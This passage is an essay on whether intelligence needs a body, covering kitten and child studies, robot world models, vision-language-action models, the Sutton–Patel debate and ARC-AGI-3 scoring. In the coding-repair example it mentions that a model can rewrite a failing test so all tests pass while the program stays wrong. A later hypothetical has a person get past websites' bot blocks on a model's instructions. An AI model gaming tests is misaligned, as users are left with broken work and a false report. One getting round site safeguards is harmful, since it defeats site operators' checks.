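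*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the research program around this experiment. In one follow-up, each kitten walked while it could use one eye and rode while it could use the other. Later it avoided the cliff only when looking through the eye it had used while walking. Held's team also tested people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side. People who walked around in the prisms learned to compensate, but people who were pushed in a wheelchair or steered it themselves did not. The team concluded that people have to practice the same kind of movement they need to correct, which makes the benefit of acting real but rather narrow.

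Other researchers had trouble repeating these results, especially the kitten experiment. Some found that people adapted equally well whether they moved or an experimenter moved them. Richard Walk, who had helped invent the visual cliff, suspected that the riding kittens had been bored. He and his colleagues gave some kittens moving toy cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens in both groups could tell the cliff's deep side from its shallow side, although they had not walked and the ones watching toy cars had mostly just paid attention. Kittens that got as much light but had nothing interesting to attend to could not tell them apart.

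Another objection is that the experiment judges whether a kitten sees depth by where it puts its feet. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* cites the argument that the riding kittens may have seen exactly what the walkers saw but had not yet learned to connect it to their own steps. If so, the experiment is about how kittens control their movement, not about perception, and still less about thought.

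Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three claims about the role of movement in learning to perceive: that it helps, that it is a necessary cause, and that it is part of what perceiving is. Held thought it was a necessary cause. Given the attention study, the evidence from kittens supports only the claim that it helps.

#### The same experiment with software

Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind ran a software version of the carousel in 2021. Two identical networks learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. One chose the moves. The other learned from the same screens, moves and scores, in the same order, but its own choices never affected the game. The second network played far worse in many games.

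The researchers traced much of the problem to uncorrected mistakes. Suppose the second network wrongly predicts that jumping into a pit earns points. The first network never jumps, so the data never contain a jump, and nothing corrects the mistake until the second network has to play. Letting the second network generate even a tenth or a fifth of the data itself removed much of the gap. Boredom can't explain this result, because the network processed every frame. But again, it failed to learn how to act. The result doesn't show that a passive learner would be worse at describing the game or predicting what happens next.

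### Children who cannot crawl or walk

If thinking about space depended on moving through it, children who have never moved much should have trouble thinking about space. Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test of this than cerebral palsy, because the brain injury that causes cerebral palsy can also damage language directly. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that drive the muscles. Children with type 2 can usually sit, but without treatment they never crawl or walk. Children with type 1 can't sit up on their own, and many lose the ability to speak.

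*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* describes three experiments with young children who had type 2 spinal muscular atrophy and had never crawled. They were as good as healthy children of the same age at finding hidden objects and at using words about space, and they did better in one search task. In that task, an adult hid a toy in one hand, passed the hand under three cloths in turn and left the toy under the second. Healthy toddlers of two and a half tend to reach for the last cloth the hand visited, while many of the children with the disease chose correctly. James Rivière, who ran these studies, suspected that moving their arms slowly gave the children time to think before they reached. He and Roger Lécuyer then strapped small weights to healthy toddlers' arms, and these toddlers also searched better.

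Children with type 1 move much less than this, but they still usually learn to understand language. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a review of studies in which parents report the words and gestures their children know, notes that type 1 usually does not affect intelligence. In one Italian group, 81 percent of the children had normal comprehension at eight months.

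Some of the evidence is less encouraging. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review, links cognitive performance with motor skills, but notes that studies have used such different tests that their results are hard to compare. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* reports an association between fine motor skills and cognitive development in treated children with type 1. This could be because using the hands helps children think, because children with weak hands score badly on tests that involve handling blocks or pointing, or because the most severe forms of the disease also affect the brain.

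These cases show that crawling, walking and reaching with strong arms aren't necessary for language or ordinary spatial reasoning, although they probably help most children. The cases don't show that a child could learn without any control over what happens, because these children, unlike the second Atari network, aren't passive. A baby who can't lift her head can still move her eyes, cry, and smile at someone who smiles back, and adults bring her things because of what she does.

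### Why roboticists expected the body to come first

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already do well at checkers and intelligence tests, but no machine could see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have evolved under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless to us. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and we find it hard because we aren't very good at it.

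Rodney Brooks went further, arguing that moving and reacting must be the hard part, because evolution took far longer to produce animals that could do both than to get from apes to writing. He expected reason and language to come fairly easily to a machine that could already move and react well. He wanted robots to keep looking at the world instead of consulting an internal description of it. His laboratory built their control systems in layers, starting with one that avoided obstacles, then adding one that wandered and others that looked for things. One of the robots collected empty soda cans from people's desks.

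Moravec's observation has held up fairly well. Brooks's conclusion has not, because systems have learned to reason without first learning to move. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but not load a washing machine would be a clear example, though it would have learned from people who had learned to move first.

Brooks has also doubted that progress in language would help robots. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, a forum discussion, quotes him as saying that language is unrelated to the hard problems of robotics. In a 2025 essay he argued that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and video captures none of what they detect. This is a specific, testable version of the claim that a missing sense sets a limit.

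### Learning the world from video

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years before leaving to found a company devoted to world models, thinks language models are useful but won't lead to human-like learning. In a 2022 paper he noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and attributed this to a world model the teenager already has. Someone who knows how heavy objects behave can tell that driving off a cliff is a bad idea without trying it.

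LeCun proposed that machines acquire such a model mostly by watching, but he thinks it is a mistake to have them predict every pixel of a video. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a network that tries will waste capacity. He suggests turning each part of the video into a list of numbers and having the network predict the lists for parts it can't see. The lists can then leave out unpredictable details and keep predictable ones, such as where a car is going. Once the model can also predict the effect of an action, it can plan by predicting the results of several sequences of actions and choosing the one that ends closest to the goal.

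Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of video, with no information about actions. Then they added a second network and trained it on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the movement commands. They gave the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a different place. It predicted the results of many possible movements, compared them with the picture, carried out the best first movement and planned again. On arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts.

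V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 16,000 hours of plain video for every hour of recorded action. Watching apparently taught it most of what it needed to know about how objects move, and a small amount of action data let it use that knowledge to control a robot arm. But picking up a cup is an easy task by 2026 standards. V-JEPA 2 also had trouble planning far ahead, because small errors in its predictions add up, and it was sensitive to the camera's position.

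*Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work on models that predict future video and robot movements together. One such model, from Nvidia researchers, generalized to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading robot models without video prediction. It isn't clear that these systems need to predict the future while they act. *Fast-WAM* (2026) kept video prediction during training but switched it off when the robot was working, and performance hardly dropped. Removing it from training hurt performance much more. If that holds generally, predicting what happens next is mainly a good way to learn about the world, and a robot can often act well afterward without explicit predictions.

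### Language on top or underneath

Pezzulo and colleagues agree with LeCun that world models are the missing piece, but they emphasize acting much more. In their account, an animal learns how its surroundings respond to it, and people later attach words to what they already know. A child has dropped and broken things before hearing the word "fragile". Robot developers reverse this order, starting with a model that has learned from text and pictures and adding movement last. Pezzulo and colleagues think this partly reflects convenience, because text is abundant, compact and easy to process on current chips, while sensation and movement are none of these.

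They support the account with five examples from the brain, one of which is navigation. When a rat explores an enclosure, some cells in its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, each fire at one place. Cells in the neighboring entorhinal cortex each fire at many places, which form a regular grid of triangles across the floor. These grid cells work like a coordinate system. As the rat moves, its brain uses the speed and direction of its movement to update its position, even when it can't see landmarks. Before the rat sets off toward a goal, the hippocampal cells for the places ahead sometimes fire in order, as if the rat were trying out the route.

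The same cells seem to handle things that aren't places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever to raise the pitch of a tone and let go when it reached the right pitch. Cells of the kinds that track location fired at particular pitches. In another, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, so each character had a position on a map with competence on one axis and popularity on the other. When people moved between characters in thought, brain scans showed activity that peaked at every 60 degrees of direction on this map, which is what a triangular grid would produce, since its axes are 60 degrees apart. Pezzulo and colleagues take this as a sign that abstract thought may be a kind of internal navigation.

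The second finding doesn't establish this conclusion, for the same reason that the brain-scan evidence on words like "kick" fell short. The grid-like signal shows up while people think about the characters, but it could accompany the thinking without producing it. The grid also doesn't seem to come from acting. Grid cells already show their pattern before a young animal has explored anything, and the writers suggest that movement calibrates a system that evolution has largely built. Xie and Alanwar reported that language models, which have never moved through space, also represent places with map-like coordinates.

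Another example is how the brain tells the effects of its own actions from everything else. When it sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which use it to predict what the movement will feel or look like and cancel that out. This is why the room seems to stay still when you move your eyes. If you push gently on the side of one eyeball with a finger, the room appears to jump, because the eye moved without the usual command. This is also why people find it hard to tickle themselves. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the sense of having caused an action comes from this mechanism, and that when it fails, people may attribute their own actions to someone else.

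This mechanism requires acting, since a learner that issues no commands has no copies of them to compare. But a copy is easy to provide: the robot in the cup example needed only a record of how hard it tapped.

Pezzulo and colleagues say that nobody knows which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They add that passive and active learning may end up with similar representations of a domain such as space, and that passive training may or may not run into a limit. Their paper makes a good case that human cognition develops from action, but it leaves open whether other cognition, such as a machine's, has to develop that way.

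### How developers teach a language model to move

A vision-language-action model starts as an ordinary multimodal model, already trained on text and captioned pictures. It is then trained on recordings of robots at work. Typically, a person steers the robot by remote control while its camera images and joint movements are recorded, so each moment of the recording pairs what the cameras captured with the movement the robot made next.

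Google's RT-2, from 2023, predicted a robot's movements the way it predicted text. Its developers divided the range of each joint or gripper movement into 256 steps and gave each step a token. When told to pick up the extinct animal, the model chose a toy dinosaur from the objects on the table, although no one had shown the robot that task.

Many newer models use a separate network for movement. *GR-3 Technical Report (2025)* describes one that learns by a method called flow matching, which teaches the network to turn random numbers into a sensible movement. During training, a program mixes the recorded movement with random noise in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

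mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded movement

The network gets the mixture, the value of t, the camera image and the instruction, and has to output the recorded movement minus the noise. Suppose the person moved the gripper 6 millimeters to the right, the noise is −2, and t is 0.5. The mixture is 2 and the correct output is 8. When the robot runs, it starts from a random number and follows the network's outputs in several small steps to reach a movement. A real model does this for all the joints and many moments at once.

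GR-3 also keeps training on ordinary pictures and text, in equal amounts with the robot data, and adds the usual next-token penalty to the movement penalty. Its developers found that this preserved what the original model knew and helped the robot follow instructions about objects it had not handled. Without such precautions, a model can act on what it sees and ignore the instruction, as one of the simulated robots Xie and Alanwar tested did.

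### Where robots stand

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the model's success rate on more than 200 tasks was 30 to 100 percent higher than that of earlier models, and that the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. The same model can control both a humanoid with five-fingered hands and a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

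The most practical test took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot from Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96 percent success rate. One Google model tracked the overall job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. This is still a proof of concept. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was running.

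General-purpose language models have also learned to control robots without a movement network of their own. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practiced five times, each time in a different room, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41.

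The pattern of failures fits Moravec's paradox. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model got the robot to its destination in every walking test. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A piano key moves in one direction, but cloth folds in ways that are hard to predict, and a wet plate is hard to hold.

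The same models are improving quickly on real robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) on a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 percent, and its successor averaged 41.2 percent two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid tries.

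Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into an index. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

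These rankings are the best evidence that language has something to offer robotics. Systems that learned mostly from text and pictures now control robots better than systems that learned mostly from robots. Their developers don't publish their full training data, so the models may have learned from more robot recordings than outsiders know. Their performance also depends on how engineers connect them to the robot. Anthropic's red team found that models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separately trained controller that already knows how to move. The language model then decides what to do while the controller keeps the robot upright, somewhat like Pezzulo's picture of a brain that plans on top of older circuits.

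There is some evidence against Brooks's argument about touch. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who had listed everyday tasks he expected to stay out of robots' reach for a while, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. He thought both would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did them within months, using only cameras and many demonstrations. A person doing these tasks by remote control feels the resistance only indirectly, if at all, so the skill can't have depended on it much. It is less certain that a robot could handle a washing machine full of wet clothes without a sense of force.

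### Does learning to act improve other thinking?

If acting taught a model something general, a language model trained on robot or simulator data should get better at problems unrelated to robots. Experiments so far mostly show improvement in control and in spatial reasoning closely related to it. They don't show that action data improve reasoning in general.

The most favorable result comes from *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), by Jiannan Xiang and colleagues. They let a program act in a simulated house, where it searched for ways to reach goals such as setting a table and also wandered at random. They then trained GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion weights, on text records of these sessions, while keeping the weights most important for ordinary language close to their old values. The trained models improved by an average of 64 percent on 18 tasks, including planning household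 jobs, counting objects and following an object as someone carries it from room to room.

The models improved after practicing simulated actions, and some of the tasks differed from the ones they had practiced. But almost all the tasks were about objects and places, which GPT-J was weak at to begin with. The experience also reached it as written descriptions, so stories about people moving things around a house might have taught it as much. Without that comparison, we can't credit the improvement to acting.

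Robot training can also damage a model. Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, combined a language model with pictures and robot data. Its smallest version scored 87 percent lower on language-generation tests than the original text-only model, while the largest, with 562 billion weights, scored only 4 percent lower. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the training mixture, so it can't explain the whole loss, but there was no sign that it helped with language either. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) also starts from the problem that training on robot data disrupts what a model learned earlier. Researchers at Physical Intelligence blocked the movement network's training signal from altering the rest of the model, and their robots then learned faster and followed instructions better. They would have had little reason to do this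 if they thought movement data enriched a model's general knowledge.

Two more recent projects found neither much harm nor much gain. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics (2025)* trained a model called RoboTracer to mark the path an object should take through a scene. On general tests of vision and language, it did as well as the model it was built from or slightly better. Its developers credit this to the mix of spatial data and ordinary picture questions in its training, so the slight improvement can't be attributed to action. *Robot-R1 (2025)* compared two ways of teaching a model to reason about robot tasks. Training it to imitate correct answers often made it worse at related tasks, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the right answer in its own way, improved it on all of them, though every task was about robots.

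Simulated action seems to help most when the model has to reason about its moves. *Play to Generalize* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model with 7 billion weights on simple games, including a version of Snake. The model got better at mathematics problems with diagrams, although this training contained no mathematics. This is the clearest case of a skill learned by acting that carried over to a different kind of task. But the games also gave the model thousands of problems with checkable answers, and training on any such problems tends to improve a model's reasoning.

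Repeating the carousel experiment with a modern model could separate the two explanations. One copy would choose its own moves in the game. A second copy would be given the first one's screens, moves and results and have to explain or predict them. Both would get the same amount of training and the same kind of reward. If they then did equally well on the mathematics, the benefit would have come from practice in reasoning rather than from choosing moves.

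## Goals, tools and exploration without a body

A language model can act without a body. With tools, it can run a command on a computer and choose the next one based on the result. People who think intelligence comes from pursuing goals and dealing with the consequences therefore have to explain what a model using tools lacks.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that averages a list of prices.

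1. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests. The software runs them and adds the result to the model's text. For prices of 10, 20 and 30, the test expected 20 and the program returned 30.
2. The model outputs some reasoning. The prices add up to 60, so the program may be dividing by 2 instead of 3. But 30 is also the largest price, so the program may simply be returning that.
3. The model runs the program on 10, 20 and 60. Dividing by 2 would give 45, and the largest price is 60. The program returns 45.
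4. The model edits the file so that the program divides by the number of prices, then runs the tests again. The first test passes, but a test with an empty list now fails. The old program had divided 0 by −1 and got 0, which happened to be the expected answer, while the new one tries to divide by 0.
5. The model adds a rule that an empty list averages 0, runs the tests again, gets no errors and tells the user that the program works.

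The world can correct the model only through output the model didn't write, which here means the results of running the tests or the program. Nothing checks the reasoning between runs. If the model had overlooked the largest price, it would have gone straight to the edit and happened to be right. Nothing checks the final message to the user either, and the tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. A model can even rewrite a failing test so that every test passes although the program is still wrong.

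The run on 10, 20 and 60 distinguished between two explanations, as the robot's tap on the opaque cup did. But the model's weights change only in training, so everything it has found out is in the text of the conversation. The next conversation starts without that information unless the software saves notes.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton thinks language models are the wrong starting point for a system that learns in this way, as he explained in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argues that a goal must involve changing something in the world, and that predicting the next token changes nothing, because the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts. Without a goal, on his account, no output is better than any other, so the model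 has no right answer to compare its own with and can't learn from what happens to it.

Patel objected that the next token is a right answer, since the model predicts it and adjusts when its prediction is wrong. Sutton replied that the model learns from the token only what to say, not how the world will respond. For the same reason, he denies that language models have a world model and says they imitate people who have one.

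Training text includes records of what the world did, such as chess games, laboratory results and logs of computer commands, so this distinction is not as clear as it sounds. If a log shows someone asking a computer for 17 × 24, a network that predicts 408 as the next text has predicted what the computer did. At this stage the network can't choose the command, just as someone watching a video of the sliding cup can't move the cup.

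#### Imitation as a start

Patel's main reply is that imitation gives a model a useful start. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of attempts that a model already makes. If the model tries a problem eight times and fails every time, each attempt scores exactly the average of the eight, so training doesn't make any of them more likely. A network that outputs random characters would almost never write a working program, but one that has learned from people's programs will get some right, and training can build on those.

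Sutton accepts that this could work in principle but says it has always turned out badly in practice. He thinks researchers become attached to methods that rely on human knowledge and then lose to competitors whose methods learn from experience. The history of Go programs supports him. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human players' moves. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with random play, learned only from games against itself, and beat the older program by 100 games to 0. But Go has a few exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games and determine who won each one. Nobody can simulate a hospital that well, and a program that started with random actions in a real one would do a lot of harm before it learned much.

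Sutton and Patel also disagree about children. Sutton says that babies wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to copy, and that imitation isn't a basic process of animal learning. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and make it safe to eat, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agrees about the seals but calls this copying a small addition to trial and error.

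The evidence suggests that copying matters more than Sutton claims in children past infancy, though he may be right about the first six months of life. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, showing that the steps did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children still copied them. If copying is much of what sets people apart from other animals, it is a reasonable starting point for building a system that thinks like a person.

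#### Rewards and learning during use

Patel's other reply was that developers now train models on results. He mentioned the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he contrasted mathematics, where consequences can be calculated, with the physical world, where a learner has to discover them. Software is somewhere in between, because its rules are exact but programmers usually have to run a large program to find out what a change does.

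The remaining issue is learning during use, which Patel also puts at the center of his summary of Sutton's position. Sutton says that nothing surprises a language model, because it makes no adjustment when something unexpected happens. This is wrong within a conversation. In the repair, the empty list caused an unexpected failure, and the model's next action dealt with it. But Sutton is right that the model doesn't adjust between conversations, because developers keep the weights fixed. A person who repaired the averaging program on Monday would be quicker with a similar one on Tuesday, and the model would not.

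### Intelligence as four properties

Ma and Narayanan agree with Sutton that intelligence requires goals and experience, but they argue that a digital environment can supply both. They define intelligence as having four properties:

- *Motivation* directs an agent toward better states. Something outside the symbols has to make one state better than another, so motivation needs grounding. Human ratings of a model's answers can provide it.
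- *Prediction* needs no grounding, in their view, because language models already predict text extremely well from its statistics.
- *Understanding causes* requires an agent to act and observe what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it can be digital.
- *Learning from experience* requires a way to value states and a way to reach better ones. Programs that learn chess and Go have both.

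Three of the four properties therefore need grounding, and none needs a body. Ma and Narayanan also answer biologists who say intelligence comes from the struggle to stay alive. They say survival is a long, difficult goal in a complicated world, and that any similarly difficult goal in a similarly complicated digital environment would do as well.

One proposed example is a language model that works on the internet, uses files as its memory and must earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code repairs, build small paid services and drop whatever earns least. A cooperative person transfers money and gets past bot blocks on websites, but only on the model's instructions.

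The conclusion depends heavily on the definition, whose four properties don't include having a body. Tan and Jaiswal used a definition that included physical tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. The four-property definition also seems too broad, because AlphaGo Zero arguably met it although it could only play Go. It had a reward, predicted who would win, used the rules of Go to work out where each move led, and got better at choosing moves with experience. In the internet example, the model relies on a person's body whenever a website requires one, so a system without a body could make the plans but would still need somebody to carry out some of them.

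Ma and Narayanan deliberately leave out emotion, consciousness and the ability to set one's own goals, which they regard as human properties rather than requirements for intelligence. They also concede that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, such as sensing that a stack of plates is about to fall, but say that intelligence doesn't require it. This is a large concession about human-type cognition, because people use physical intuition to pack a car, follow a story about a fight or understand a diagram of a pump. If only a body could provide that intuition, Ma and Narayanan could be right about intelligence and the critics could still be right that language models can't think as people do.

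### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that test whether a system can explore, work out causes and discover its goal, with no body involved. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't train on them.

A game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The instructions to a language model are essentially "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model is therefore given the general goal but has to discover the specific one. Whether an assigned goal could ever be the system's own is a question about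 will.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. In one published game, a maze, the player faces guards and then moving patrols. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only what people seem to know from very early in life, including that objects persist and can block one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals.

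#### How people did

The foundation had people try 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. The 486 participants came from a range of occupations and had no special training. They got at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and had up to 30 minutes per game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it.

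The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two out of ten people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. momom2, a forum commenter, compared this to "p-hacking", choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. That is too harsh, since the foundation openly states the rule, but the figure is easy to misread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 percent.

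#### How the score works

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle one as the human baseline. It then compares the system's number of actions with this baseline:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 percent. Squaring punishes a system that finds the answer by trying everything. Later levels count for more, and a level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Here is an invented game with five levels:

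| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% |

The game score is the weighted average, (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 64 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 29 percent. Without the squaring it would be about 43 percent. The final result is the average of all the game scores. A system can earn a small bonus on a level by beating the baseline, but the bonus can't make up for levels it didn't complete.

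The foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4 percent. Squaring the ratio also helps explain the average tester's score of 48 percent, since someone who finished every level with one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score only 44 percent.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In the invented game, completing only the first level at human speed would earn 6.7 percent, so the models of the time made almost no progress. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent.

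GPT-6 Astra followed at the start of September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. Models that worked out a game's rules usually played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected even systems that solved the games to need more exploration.

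The best newer models also score at or near 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, all from November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores for some of the same models, and they are much lower:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
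| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2 percent, so the ranking depends on the setup too.

#### What the setup contributes

The difference comes mostly from memory. OpenAI found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could look back at only about 40 grids. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

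Memory made even more difference for GPT-6 Astra. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every reasoning setting, including no extra reasoning. Without the adapter, it never scored above 62.7 percent. The adapter let the model keep its earlier thoughts, as a person playing the game does, so the scores with it are arguably the fairer comparison with the human testers. It did not give the model new senses, a body or a different goal.

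ARC Prize still thinks that a system with general intelligence should manage in the standard setup, where it must decide for itself what to write down, and now reports both scores. Astra's notes were unusually compact. One recorded the turn number (five), the player's row and column, that the player was carrying nothing and that it faced west. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze with the guards, then added programs for fighting and for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the grid.

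Software designed around particular games can give a model the designer's knowledge as well as memory. When the ARC Prize Foundation tried one such program, from Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and stayed at 0 on another. This is why the foundation doesn't report scores on the public games, which designers can study.

#### Learning without changing the weights

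These results are the best evidence on what is left of Sutton's argument. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open Qwen model. The system tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files. It is not trained on the test games. It scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. A system can therefore learn an unfamiliar game well by taking notes, without changing its weights.

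Notes may not be enough for a job that lasts years. People finish the games in minutes, the same action always gets the same response, and each game ends in a definite win. In ordinary office work the goal is often vague and the feedback late, and Hong found that the best models still fall short at such work.

The comparison with people has other limits. The score counts actions but not thinking, so a model can consider a hundred possible moves before it makes one, while the human testers worked against a clock. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games. The foundation suspects that developers did this, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test, which use puzzles that don't respond to the player. It made the private games different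 from the public ones so that such training would help less, but it can't rule out that practice on other games helped.

The results also weaken the worry about physical intuition. The games rely on the ideas that objects block one another, fall and bounce, and models without bodies played them as well as the better human testers did. Those models had learned from people's writing, and most had also learned from pictures, so they may have picked up some of these ideas secondhand. Objects bouncing on a grid are also much simpler than wet laundry, which the same models still fail to handle when they control robots. A body may therefore matter more for the detailed feel of materials than for basic ideas about objects.

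### How children and models look for causes

Children's play is the usual standard for exploration without instructions, and some psychologists argue that language models lack this kind of exploration. Alison Gopnik and colleagues study it with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when a child puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. The child has to work out which blocks are blickets.

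In a 2014 study, Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds and adults either a box that needed one blicket to light up or a box that needed two at once. Everyone then saw new blocks. Block D did nothing on its own in three tries, and neither did block E, but D and F together lit the box. If one blicket is enough, F is a blicket and D isn't, but if the box needs two, both are. Children who had seen the two-blicket box tended to conclude that D was a blicket. Adults who had seen the same evidence mostly stuck to the more usual rule that one cause is enough.

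Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik and colleagues later built an on-screen version that children could explore freely and programs could also play. Young children worked out the unusual rules by running their own tests. Many learning programs of 2022, including large language models such as GPT-3, had trouble applying what they learned about one set of blocks to another. Eunice Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik concluded in 2023 that language models are good at passing on what people already know but poor at discovering new causes, because discovery requires seeking the truth about the world.

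In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues had newer language models choose their own tests on a text version of the detector. The models reliably found the blickets when one was enough to activate the detector and did much worse when it took two, even when the evidence for each rule was equally good. In this respect the models reasoned more like adults than like children. The researchers suggested that the models had picked up the adult bias toward one-blicket rules from adults' writing. When the researchers had a model list several possible rules and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted, the bias shrank considerably.

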